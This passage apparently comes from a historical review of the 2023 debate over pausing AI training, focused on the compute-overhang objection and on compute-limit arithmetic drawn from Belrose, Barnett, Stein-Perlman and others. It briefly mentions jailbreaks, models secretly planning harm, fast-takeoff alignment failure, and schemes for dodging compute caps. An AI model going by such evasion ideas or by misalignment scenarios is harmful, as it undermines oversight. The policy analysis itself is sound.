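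Overhang does not come up in Struckman and Kupiec's account. If a pause is not going to happen, there is little reason to ask what would build up during it, so its absence does not mean that the objection was considered and rejected. The sample is also small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged the sampling bias.

A few signatories did want restrictions long enough for overhang to matter. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. Vardi and two others suggested regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

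### Ng and LeCun's case against the pause

Two of the best-known AI researchers opposed the letter without using the overhang argument. On 7 April Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, held an online discussion titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also publicly opposed the pause that week, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

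LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he compared designing safeguards for human-level AI to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist. He expected such AI within a few decades but thought it would need new ideas as well as larger language models.

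Ng emphasised that a model better than GPT-4 would benefit education, healthcare and other fields. He thought that competing laboratories would never agree to slow down, and that a government ban would be "terrible innovation policy". He said governments could force companies to shut down their servers if AI did cause harm. In *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, an issue of his newsletter, Ng summarised his case: the letter's fears were unrealistic, a pause was unworkable without harmful government intervention, and a pause would slow valuable innovation while achieving little.

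Barnett and others defended gradual progress by arguing that safety research works better on more advanced models, and LeCun's seat belt comparison resembles that argument. But LeCun did not think AI was close enough to being dangerous for a sudden jump to make it so. If larger language models cannot become dangerously capable, a jump in their size is not very dangerous either. Ng did favour gradual release, with companies first trying products on a small scale and fixing any problems. This would limit the harm from a faulty product, but it would not prevent a large jump in training.

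### Altman's response and OpenAI's plan

In February, OpenAI's Altman had named compute overhang as a reason for moving early. When asked about the letter at MIT on 13 April, however, he reportedly made a different criticism, that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). This fits his earlier view that developers should slow down at critical junctures. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release. That study delayed the release of a finished model, whereas the signatories wanted to delay training the next one.

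Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start soon, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*. A six-month pause might therefore have changed little at OpenAI. At the same event, Altman predicted that future models would improve in ways other than size, as Musto (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*. To the extent that he was right, a limit on size would matter less.

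On 30 May Altman signed a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The statement did not ask for a pause, so there was no reason to raise the overhang objection against it.

OpenAI had published a more detailed proposal eight days earlier, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed AI far more capable than AGI. They suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year. An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability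 or computing power.

A limit on yearly growth would avoid part of the overhang problem, because models would keep improving in small steps. If the effective compute developers could afford grew fourfold every year and the agreement allowed their use to double, after three years they could afford eight times as much as they were allowed to use. Under a complete halt, they could afford 64 times as much. The gap would still grow under the agreement, so ending the agreement suddenly could still cause a jump, but the jump would be smaller and start from more advanced models.

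In February OpenAI had suggested limiting the growth of training compute, but the new proposal was to limit the growth of capability itself. A capability limit would also cover gains from better algorithms, but developers would have to predict a model's capability before training it. OpenAI did not suggest a rate or a way to measure it.

The three founders thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to prevent superintelligence, because the potential benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year and more and more organisations were trying. They added that even a global surveillance regime might fail to stop it. These reasons explain the difficulty better than the risk. Given what Altman had written in February, overhang may have been part of the risk they had in mind, but they did not mention it.

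## The case that a pause would backfire, September 2023

A six-month pause in training starting on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. By then the Effective Altruism Forum was in the middle of its debate week, an exchange of invited essays on pausing AI. Ben West announced it on 8 September and thanked, among others, Vaintrob and Addison, who had shared Barnett's threads with the forum's readers in the spring. West thought the letter was unlikely to bring about a pause. But it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk, and many questions about that were still open.

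### The debate week

The format loosely followed Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which invited writers respond to each other's essays. Three essays opened the debate on 16 September, and West planned to release one more each day. Many participants also planned to comment on each other's work, and any forum user could reply or post an essay. West did not expect the participants to agree but hoped they would make the policy options clearer.

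Eleven people agreed to take part, none of them on behalf of their employers. They included Stein-Perlman, Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory. The EA Forum's page collecting the posts, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, lists essays by nine of the eleven, the last from 25 September.

Two of the three opening essays favoured strong regulation, but neither author wanted the pause the letter had asked for. David Manheim, of the research organisation ALTER, thought that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate, temporary pause. He wanted governments to start tracking computing power and to commit to an international system of regulation. Thomas Larsen, of the Center for AI Policy, proposed a United States agency that would license the most advanced systems and could halt development in an emergency. He was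 not advocating a pause at that time, and he expected that if governments paused only the largest training runs and changed nothing else, companies would start much larger ones as soon as the pause ended.

The third opening essay was the only one opposed to pausing in general. It drew 167 comments, twice as many as any other post on the forum's page. Its author, Nora Belrose, was head of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at EleutherAI, which does open research on language models.

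### Belrose's premises

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in at least three ways. It would make safety research worse, make a fast takeoff more likely, and drive AI research underground or into countries with looser rules. Overhang is part of the second. Her reasoning about it has four premises:

1. Researchers learn to make AI safe mainly through feedback from successive models.
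2. Without a pause, AI improves gradually enough for this feedback to work.
3. A realistic pause would leave hardware research free.
4. When the pause ended, developers could use several years of hardware improvements at once.

From these she concluded that the end of a pause could bring a fast takeoff.

Belrose began by arguing that because governments do not pause most new technologies, people who want a moratorium should have to show that its benefits would clearly outweigh its harms. Elmore commented that Belrose could have stopped there, because this was where they disagreed. Who carries the burden of proof affects how strong the overhang objection has to be. If advocates of a pause carry it, Belrose needs to show only that a dangerous jump is plausible, but if developers have to justify building more powerful systems, she needs to show that the jump would do more harm than the extra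 time would do good.

#### Feedback from successive models

Belrose used "alignment" to mean getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. Researchers improve it by observing how a system behaves, then choosing and applying a correction. A pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, and she thought they could already align those fairly well. Prompts called jailbreaks can manipulate a model into saying something harmful, but she did not count them as evidence against this view, because even the best people can be manipulated.

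She argued from history that a pause would hurt alignment research. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They mostly produced theory, which she thought helped very little and may have spread misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter".

This comparison is fairly weak. Chris Leong, a commenter, pointed out that very few people had worked on alignment in those years, and researchers in a pause would at least have GPT-4 to experiment on. Greg Colbourn thought GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of empirical work. Belrose replied to Leong that she expected research of considerably lower quality, not a return to pure theory. That is more plausible, but if Colbourn was even roughly right, quality would decline only if the pause lasted several years.

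#### Gradual progress by default

Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and researchers can use well-tested older systems to help align the new one. She noted that people far more pessimistic than her, including Yudkowsky and Soares, also thought AI was dangerous largely because developers might have only one chance to get alignment right.

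She thought takeoff would probably be slow if nobody intervened. One of her reasons was that a model's capabilities follow a power law in training compute, so each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. Another was a recent analysis of abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It found that these abilities develop gradually and predictably when measured with better methods.

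Diminishing returns would also make a jump after a pause smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's error by a fifth. Sixteen times as much compute then reduces it by about 24%, and 256 times as much by about 42%. A modest fall in error can greatly change what a model can do, so the jump might still be dangerous. But if the power law is evidence that ordinary progress is gradual, it is also evidence that a sudden increase in compute does less than its size suggests.

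#### Hardware left free

Most pause proposals, including the letter and the main proposal of the campaign group PauseAI, did not cover research on new hardware. Belrose thought governments would find hardware research much harder to pause than AI training, because graphics processors are also used in consumer electronics and in many kinds of scientific and commercial work.

The price-performance of these processors doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster in ten years and 256 times faster in twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use this hardware to train more powerful models more cheaply. Belrose expected this to cause a rapid and fairly discontinuous increase in capabilities. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, a version that the AI researcher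 Jacob Steinhardt hosted on a blog, softened some of her criticism of earlier alignment research but kept these figures.

Part of the gain would arrive during the pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* points out that language models do much better when they can generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and that cheaper hardware makes this more affordable. Belrose presented this as a problem for a pause, because existing models would keep getting more powerful. But it also means that researchers would not spend ten years studying an unchanging GPT-4, and that the models available at the end of the pause would be somewhat closer to the ones that followed.

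### From better chips to a jump

Without a pause, developers in the tenth year would have had the same chips, 16 times better than the old ones, and would already have been using them. The improvement in hardware therefore doesn't count against a pause. The objection depends on the overhang and how quickly developers close it.

If budgets stay constant and developers normally spend all of them, the gap after ten years is indeed 16 times, because the pause has kept training runs at their original size. If developers catch up fully after a pause, people lose the chance to study the models in between. In this case, those models would have been 2, 4 and 8 times the original size and would have arrived two and a half years apart.

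Budgets are unlikely to stay constant, though, so the gap could be larger or smaller than Belrose's figure:

| Budget after ten years | Improvement in price-performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the original | 16 times | 4 times |
| Unchanged | 16 times | 16 times |
| Four times the original | 16 times | 64 times |

A pause might shrink budgets by making large clusters less profitable, or increase them if companies expected a race afterwards. She did not estimate either effect. Better algorithms would add to the gap only in special cases, such as methods that work only in very large runs.

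A sixteenfold increase is also smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about seventy times as much training compute. That step took under three years and did not cause a fast takeoff. A jump of the same size could be more dangerous from a higher starting point, but Belrose would have to show that the pause would end close to the dangerous level. Her figure for twenty years, a 256-fold increase, is much larger than any recent step between generations. At her rate, the increase over six months would be only about 15%.

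How fast developers close the gap depends partly on which chips they already own. Better price-performance in new chips does not make old ones faster, so a laboratory that bought few chips during the pause would have to order and install more before it could train a much larger model. One that had been buying new chips to run existing models could switch them to training much sooner. Her word "immediately" fits the second case better, and that case is quite likely if cheap hardware makes existing models as useful as she expected.

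### Lifting the pause gradually

Belrose agreed that the size of the overhang would depend on how quickly governments lifted the pause, and that an ideal policy would lift it slowly. But she thought this could not fully solve the problem, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than if there had been no pause.

This is correct if the limit eventually stops holding developers back. Suppose a pause lasts ten years, budgets stay constant, and governments then raise the limit until developers catch up with the hardware. The limit has to rise by the four doublings that built up during the pause, plus any that occur while it is rising.

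| Time taken to lift the limit | Doublings to make up | Growth in the largest legal run |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 | 16 times in one step |
| 2.5 years | 5 | 4.0 times a year |
| 5 years | 6 | 2.3 times a year |
| 10 years | 8 | 1.7 times a year |
| 20 years | 12 | 1.5 times a year |
| No pause | – | 1.3 times a year |

Growth while the limit is being lifted is always faster than it would be without a pause, but the difference is small if the limit is lifted slowly. Spending was growing in 2023, and Larsen estimated that the compute available to laboratories was increasing about fourfold a year. With Belrose's hardware figures, lifting the limit over two and a half years would only have restored that pace. If budgets also kept growing during the pause, the limit would need to be lifted over a much longer period.

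Belrose's stronger objection was political. She distinguished the ideal pause from the one governments would be likely to adopt, and did not believe they would follow a carefully designed schedule. She expected some Western countries to pause while others continued, because each country could gain so much economically and militarily by staying out. As the others caught up, pressure to end the pause quickly would grow. Party politics would decide when and how to end it, with little regard for the state of safety research. Enforcement would also get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. Manheim complained that nobody in the debate was proposing a temporary pause in a few countries, but Belrose was predicting what governments would do, whatever campaigners asked for.

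That prediction is a problem for the overhang argument. If other countries keep training more powerful models, as she assumed, the world's most advanced AI keeps improving during the pause. When the paused countries resume, they may be catching up with systems that already exist elsewhere and that people have had some chance to learn from. The full gap opens worldwide only if the pause is global, which she thought highly unlikely. Overhang could still do harm after a partial pause, for instance if the paused countries had far more chips than the rest and suddenly overtook them, or if foreign laboratories kept their findings secret. But a partial pause, the kind most likely to end in a disorderly way, would build up a smaller worldwide overhang than a global one.

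Gideon Futerman, another commenter, had a different reason for thinking that Belrose's predictions did not fit together. She expected countries that paused to leave hardware research alone, as if AI were an important but fairly ordinary technology, but also to be tempted to go to war over AI projects abroad, as if it threatened their survival. Futerman accepted that either could happen but thought it very unlikely that both would. A government willing to bomb foreign data centres would presumably also be willing to restrict chips, which would reduce the overhang.

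Belrose concluded that if a pause had any serious flaw, the resulting overhang would probably add more risk than the extra alignment research would remove. She did not quantify either effect.

### How much overhang mattered to Belrose

In the comments on 21 September, Belrose put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if efforts to enforce a global pause worked, because she thought enforcement would very probably require some form of global government. She ranked tyranny as the dominant effect of such a pause, followed by the extra risk of a fast takeoff and then a possible benefit to alignment research.

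If the two catastrophes are equally bad, overhang would have mattered as much to her as tyranny only if a fast takeoff after the pause raised the risk of alignment failure from 1–2% to about 30%. She could therefore still have opposed a global pause even if she had been persuaded that there would be no overhang. She made this explicit on 19 September, when she added a note at the top of her essay describing her opposition as "disjunctive". She thought that a global pause was unlikely to be achievable, and that it would do more harm than good if achieved.

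Manheim objected that Belrose had not specified what kind of enforcement she had in mind in her estimate for tyranny. An international body with military powers that stopped the production of graphics processors would be very different from an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose answered that she gave the ordinary treaty some probability but thought global government would very likely be necessary. She did not say how she divided the 30–40% between the two.

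The estimate for alignment failure was low partly because of what Belrose called the white box argument. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts all of these numbers to improve the model's performance, and Belrose thought it would almost surely make the model less likely to plan secretly to harm people. Byrnes replied that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that developers can look at the parameters without understanding them.

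Stein-Perlman pointed out that if alignment is easy, a pause is less beneficial, but a jump is also less harmful. Optimism about alignment therefore counts against a pause mainly if it depends on smooth progress. Belrose's optimism largely did, since she attributed nearly all the remaining risk to fast takeoff. Overhang was therefore important to her view of alignment, even though she thought alignment was a fairly small part of the total danger.

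Overhang also mattered more for the pauses she considered realistic. Her figure for tyranny applies only to a global pause that works. If a few Western countries paused, she thought the main problems would be overhang, less careful developers elsewhere and the risk of international conflict. She thought overhang was also a concern, though a less acute one, with slowing AI without stopping it. She called general slowing a more reasonable position that was harder to argue against, and she was willing to support regulation that depended on tests for dangerous capabilities.

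### Barnett on a pause that nobody wants to end

Belrose referred readers to Barnett's debate-week essay of 19 September for more on tyranny. Barnett mostly set aside the costs of a brief pause and asked what would happen if a pause did not end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

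Scientists soon ended their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the combining of genetic material from different organisms, but other moratoriums on technology have lasted longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany took its oldest nuclear reactors offline for what was meant to be three months, but the moratorium became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Barnett thought a pause on AI could easily be extended in the same way, partly because he saw no method of proving that a new system was safe. He doubted that companies could provide such a proof, if it were required, even in decades.

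Overhang was another reason Barnett expected a pause to be extended. Capabilities might jump "almost overnight" when a pause ended, and because people would expect this jump, they might extend the pause repeatedly or lift it only very slowly. He had made a similar prediction in the spring, and now used it to argue that even a pause meant to be temporary could have much the same effect as an indefinite one.

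His historical examples show that temporary bans can last, which makes his range of 10–50% more believable. None of them supports the idea that governments would keep a ban because they feared a sudden leap in technology once it ended. Germany, for example, did not keep its oldest reactors closed for that reason. The role he gives overhang is a guess about how governments would reason.

His guess also conflicts with Belrose's. She expected pressure to end a pause too quickly, while he expected reluctance to end it at all. Both could be right about different pauses. In the partial pause Belrose had in mind, governments that see rivals overtaking them have a strong reason to resume. In a working global pause, governments have no rivals to catch up with and are freer to worry about the jump. But that worry may itself prevent the fast takeoff. If governments extend the pause or lift it very slowly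 because they fear a jump, the harm comes mainly from the length of the pause and from what they do to enforce it.

Barnett thought this harm could be severe. He estimated that 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI, and that this much computation cost only about $1 million in 2023. Even if an international ban on chip technology raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, he thought continued progress might bring it back down within a decade. Algorithms were improving faster than hardware. In computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every nine months. If that rate applied to AI in general and hardware performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, a training run that cost $1 million at the start of a ten-year pause would cost about $6 at the end. A ban would probably slow both trends, but even a much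 smaller fall in cost would let a great many people afford dangerous training runs.

Barnett thought governments might have to build a global police state to keep a pause going for more than a few decades, although he was uncertain about this. He would have accepted such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing that. He also considered the delay itself harmful, since advanced AI might make people far richer and help cure diseases. On balance, he thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, but he was quite uncertain about a brief one.

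## Replies about the size of the jump and the compute limit, April to September 2023

Barnett and Belrose both expected a long pause to end in a large jump. Stein-Perlman worked on the question of what would determine its size. He raised the subject on 17 April 2023 in *Slowing AI: Foundations*, a long list of considerations, and returned to it on 14 September in *Cruxes for overhang*, which AI Impacts published. Two days later, about five hours after Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* went up, Stein-Perlman posted a series of comments on it.

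Stein-Perlman agreed with Belrose that a pause could create an overhang and that a sudden increase in training compute would be bad. He also opposed an immediate moratorium. But he thought such an increase would be less likely, smaller and less harmful than she did.

### Total time and crunch time

Stein-Perlman's essay for debate week, *How to think about slowing AI*, distinguishes the time until developers deploy catastrophically dangerous AI from the length of crunch time, the period just before that deployment. He wanted both to be longer but considered extra crunch time especially valuable, partly because it lets a laboratory do more of the extra work needed to make that particular system safe. If progress partly catches up after a pause, dangerous AI arrives later but crunch time is shorter, so a pause can force a choice between the two.

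Suppose that without a pause dangerous AI would arrive in ten years, and the last two of those years would be crunch time. With a pause it arrives in eleven years, but catching up leaves only one year of crunch time. People gain two ordinary years and lose one year of crunch time, so the pause is worthwhile if a year of crunch time is worth less than two ordinary years. In general, a pause that shortens crunch time is worthwhile if

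value of a crunch-time year, in ordinary years < 1 + (delay ÷ crunch time lost)

If growth fully catches up after the pause, there is no delay, so the pause does harm whenever crunch time is worth more than ordinary time. If growth instead resumes at its old rate, the delay is a gain with no loss of crunch time.

Stein-Perlman told Belrose that he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate amount of extra time. He thought he valued total time more than she did because he was more pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic that research on existing models would help with powerful ones. Belrose placed little value on the extra years because she expected research during a pause to be poor.

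Some readers thought crunch time should be valued less highly relative to earlier time. Colbourn and another commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* doubted that alignment research would become much more productive with newer systems. If they were right, a pause could be worthwhile even if developers caught up almost completely. One commenter thought crunch time had already begun with GPT-4. Stein-Perlman disagreed, and expected to recognise it about a year in advance from the nearly dangerous capabilities of new models. Another commenter asked for criteria, without which nobody could tell whether crunch time had started.

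In the essay, Stein-Perlman also wrote that it would be great if all the leading laboratories slowed down together during crunch time, but bad if they did so in 2023, because they would use up their lead and be less able to slow down later. He thought a short United States moratorium would be bad too unless strong regulation followed it, and overhang was only part of his reason. The moratorium would delay dangerous AI slightly, but progress would then be faster for a while, when time mattered more, and more laboratories would be near the front, some of them less careful.

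### Whether money can buy a much larger run

Belrose assumed that cheaper chips would quickly lead to larger training runs. Stein-Perlman doubted that the cost of chips was the main limit on the size of runs. In April 2023 he put the cost of a final training run for a large language model at about $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth about $1 trillion. He wondered why nobody had done a billion-dollar run.

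Belrose expected ten years of better chips to allow a training run 16 times larger than GPT-4's. On those figures, a company could already have bought a run that size for $640 million, less than a thousandth of what such a company was worth. Gwern had pointed to this gap between what developers could afford and what they were spending in March, and cheaper chips alone might not remove whatever was keeping developers from closing it.

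Stein-Perlman did not know what the obstacle was, but he had two guesses. Returns might diminish sharply once a run was more than a couple of orders of magnitude larger than those of established models, or it might be so hard to make enough chips work together that a very large run would take years. He added in *Cruxes for overhang* that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though he did not know how much better. A laboratory coming out of a pause would not have done that smaller run.

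These guesses count more against Barnett's millionfold jump than against Belrose's sixteenfold one. A sixteenfold increase is only 1.2 orders of magnitude, within the range that Stein-Perlman thought might still give good returns. Engineers could also use a long pause to learn how to connect more chips, since most proposals would not forbid that. Still, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* later estimated that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing a product. Epoch AI also expected investors who were unsure of returns to scale up in steps, checking how each product did before paying for a larger one.

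### How AI progress speeds up AI progress

Calculations of overhang usually assume that computing power and budgets grow during a pause as they would have without one. Stein-Perlman pointed out that some of this growth depends on new models. Better AI tools speed up research. Better products bring in revenue, attract investment and make it easier to hire and keep researchers, and their users generate data for further training. Frightening capabilities can slow progress by prompting regulation or restraint, but he expected new models to speed it up overall.

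A pause interrupts these feedback loops, so a laboratory that resumes afterwards has less to catch up on. Suppose the largest affordable training run would normally grow fourfold a year, and the feedback loops account for one of the two doublings each year. After a three-year pause, the largest affordable run would be 8 times as large as before the pause, instead of 64 times as large if the old trend had continued.

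The same loops make takeoff faster if there is no pause. Stein-Perlman concluded that a pause would make a fast takeoff worse, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. This weakens Belrose's comparison with gradual progress, because progress without a pause might not stay gradual.

Her own figure leaves out growth in budgets, so the argument reduces it only if a pause also slows improvement in chips. Stein-Perlman noted in *How to think about slowing AI* that the effect of slowing AI on the later supply of computing power depends on how quickly supply responds to expected demand. Chip makers might invest less if they expected years of restrictions, but laboratories would still earn money from existing models during a pause, so only some of the feedback would stop.

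### The case for a high compute limit

Many of the harms Belrose predicted depend on where a compute limit is set. Stein-Perlman used illustrative numbers to show this. He supposed that without a pause, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would produce powerful AI in 2030, then compared a limit of 10^23 FLOP with one of 10^28. The costs below assume that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $40 million, and that prices stay the same.

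| Limit | Compared with GPT-4 | Cost of a run at the limit | Compared with the dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 200 times smaller | $200,000 | 10 million times smaller |
| 10^28 FLOP | 500 times larger | $20 billion | 100 times smaller |

The lower limit would forbid training even GPT-3 again. Thousands of organisations could afford to break it, and foreign laboratories could soon overtake any that obeyed. Safety researchers could use only old models or very small new ones. Under the higher limit, developers could keep training larger models for several years, and regulators would need to watch only a few very expensive projects. Stein-Perlman mostly agreed with Belrose that low limits were misguided, but concluded instead that "pauses should have a high ceiling."

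Belrose also predicted that laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of an advanced model, for example by training models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Stein-Perlman expected regulators to measure training compute, which is harder to game than the number of parameters. He agreed that losing the United States' lead would be a serious drawback and that a high compute limit would make this less likely. But he did not know how long China would take to catch up or how far the United States and its allies could slow it, and he considered both questions crucial to judging any pause.

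Gerald Monroe, another commenter, argued that a developer could get around the limit by training more than a hundred specialised models at 10^28 FLOP each and connecting them in one data centre, using over 10^30 FLOP in total. Colbourn suggested allowing each developer only about one run a year near the limit and checking its accounts for shell companies. Monroe replied that governments would cheat on behalf of their own laboratories. Nobody in the exchange showed that a hundred separate models would be as capable as one model trained with the same total compute. Still, Monroe's example shows that a limit on the size of each run might need a limit on the number of runs as well.

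### Why the limit might never need lifting

Belrose's argument requires a pause to end before powerful AI arrives. Stein-Perlman thought some pauses could last past that point. If a limit on training compute is set just below the level where AI becomes dangerous, better algorithms eventually produce dangerous AI without a larger training run. Letting a finished model do more computation when it answers a question has a similar effect. The limit stays in force, so no unused training compute is suddenly released.

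If the limit is 10^28 FLOP and a dangerous run takes 10^30, methods would have to become 100 times more efficient than they would have been in 2030 for a run within the limit to be dangerous. This takes 6.6 years if efficiency doubles every year, and five years if it doubles every nine months, the rate Barnett took from computer vision.

Stein-Perlman was aware that people could easily choose the wrong limit, because nobody knew when powerful AI would arrive. If AI became dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, a limit of 10^28 would take effect too late. He therefore suggested a more robust rule, starting at around 10^26 FLOP and doubling the limit every year. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so a limit introduced in September 2023 would reach 10^28 FLOP, the fixed limit in his example, in the spring of 2030. Unlike the fixed limit, the doubling limit would make laboratories approach that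 level slowly.

The table compares these rules using Stein-Perlman's assumption about 2030. It assumes that without a limit the largest run would grow steadily from GPT-4's size in 2023 to 10^30 FLOP in 2030, or about 4.7-fold a year. It also assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every year under every rule and that danger depends only on effective compute. As a rough measure of crunch time, the last column shows how long effective compute takes to grow the final hundredfold before AI becomes dangerous.

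| Rule | Delay beyond 2030 | Final hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 2.1 years |
| 10^23 FLOP, lifted in 2030 with full catch-up | None | One step |
| 10^26 FLOP in 2023, doubling every year | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 10^28 FLOP, never lifted | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |

The low limit brings no delay and removes crunch time, the outcome Belrose feared. The fixed limit and the doubling limit both delay dangerous AI and lengthen crunch time, so neither requires giving up one for the other. The fixed limit does better here only because it happens to be close to the assumed danger point. The doubling limit gives a shorter delay, but if AI becomes dangerous at some level above 10^26 FLOP, laboratories still approach that level in small steps.

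Ending the limit abruptly would be unsafe under either rule. If governments dropped it in 2030, the gap would be about a hundredfold under the fixed rule and eightyfold under the doubling one. Either would be larger than the seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and would come just before AI became dangerous. The case for a high limit is that, although it would still allow an overhang, governments would have less reason to drop it because it would be easier to enforce and less burdensome to obey.

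A high compute limit also does not prevent dangerous AI. Yudkowsky wanted to lower the limit over time to offset better algorithms, whereas Stein-Perlman relied on better algorithms to bring powerful AI gradually. Stein-Perlman's proposal appeals to people who think several years with nearly dangerous models would be enough to make the next ones safe. Colbourn had no reason to be satisfied with it, because he wanted a pause to last until there was global agreement on a solution to alignment.

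### Would a limit make algorithms improve faster?

The delays in the table hold only if a compute limit does not affect research on algorithms. On LessWrong, where Stein-Perlman also posted his analysis for AI Impacts, a commenter warned of an "efficiency overhang". Laboratories that expect to double their compute look for methods that use the extra chips well. If they expected no increase for years, they might search for fundamentally more efficient methods, some of which would also work in larger runs. If the limit then ended, AI could be more capable than if compute had never been limited. Byrnes had raised a similar worry in the spring, but mainly about what would happen while the limit was in force.

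Stein-Perlman doubted that laboratories would find such methods only under a limit, because efficient methods were already valuable without one. He also doubted that staff who worked on larger runs could easily switch to inventing algorithms, or that a shortage of money was holding that research back. Some improvements also become possible, or the best choice, only in larger runs.

The commenter replied that researchers were paid to find modest improvements that would probably work rather than radical ones that would probably fail. For example, they had moved only gradually to less precise arithmetic, which needs less compute, although they could have tested it earlier in small experiments. This makes it plausible that researchers neglected some radical improvements, but it does not show that a compute limit would correct that. Stein-Perlman was not confident either, and said that contrary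 opinions from people at major laboratories would change his mind.

The commenter accepted that a limit would probably gain a moderate amount of time, because researchers could not change direction immediately. The risk is greater for a limit that lasts many years. If such a limit led efficiency to double every six months instead of every year, the 6.6 years that the fixed limit gains beyond 2030 would shrink to at most 3.3.

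### A six-month pause and a ten-year pause

The table shows the gap at the end of pauses of different lengths. The middle column holds budgets constant and uses Belrose's assumption that price-performance doubles every two and a half years. The last column assumes that without a pause the largest runs would grow fourfold a year, the rate Larsen gave for the compute available to laboratories.

| Length of pause | Better chips only | Runs growing fourfold a year |
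|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 1 million times |

The six-month pause the letter proposed would create a gap in compute of between 15% and a factor of two. GPT-4 took about six doublings more compute than GPT-3, so a laboratory that caught up completely after the pause would skip at most one doubling, or about a sixth of that step. This supports Zvi's view that overhang was not a serious objection to a pause of that length.

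The gap after a longer pause depends mainly on budgets. If runs were growing fourfold a year, a two-year pause would create as large a gap as Belrose expected from ten years of better chips, so her figure is low for a period of rapidly rising spending. But the millionfold figure is unrealistic, because spending on a single run would have to rise from $40 million to about $2.6 trillion. If companies were willing to spend at most $10 billion on a run, the gap after ten years would be about 4,000 times. That is still enormous, though budgets would probably grow less if companies had no new models to sell.

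All of these figures assume full catch-up. Feedback loops, engineering problems and the time needed to install chips would make the actual jump smaller or slower. Stockpiling chips during the pause, or rushing to regain a lead, as Piper feared, could make it larger. The figures measure computing power, not capability or how close a model is to being dangerous.

The calculations also leave out the number of copies of a model that developers can run, which a limit on training does not restrict. At Belrose's rate of improvement, developers could run about 15% more copies of the same model on the same budget after six months, and 16 times as many after ten years.

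### Belrose on slowing AI without stopping it

In a reply to Stein-Perlman on 17 September, Belrose conceded that general slowing was harder to argue against than a moratorium and posed a less acute overhang problem. Another commenter, Ian David Moss, asked what the practical difference was.

One difference between a slowdown and a pause is that the gap grows more slowly under a slowdown, as it would have under the limit on yearly growth that OpenAI proposed in May. Stein-Perlman's doubling limit is a slowdown, although he discussed it as a kind of pause. Belrose's concession therefore covers much of his proposal, though she did not say whether she would support it.

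Other ways of slowing AI need not create an overhang. *Cruxes for overhang* gives the examples of making compute more expensive and reducing the spread of ideas. If compute costs more, laboratories can afford less of it, so unused capacity does not build up as it does under a limit. Stein-Perlman asked Belrose whether she sympathised with measures such as keeping research and model weights private. If she opposed all of them, he would doubt that overhang was her real reason for opposing a pause.

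She supported regulation based on capability tests and the economist Robin Hanson's proposal on legal liability for runaway AI progress. She was also open to the United States slowing other countries, depending on the details. But she favoured, with some reservations, publishing capabilities research and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. She argued that publishing weights could make a fast takeoff less dangerous by spreading AI's capabilities more widely, and she also supported open source on principle.

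## Replies that a pause need not end suddenly, September 2023

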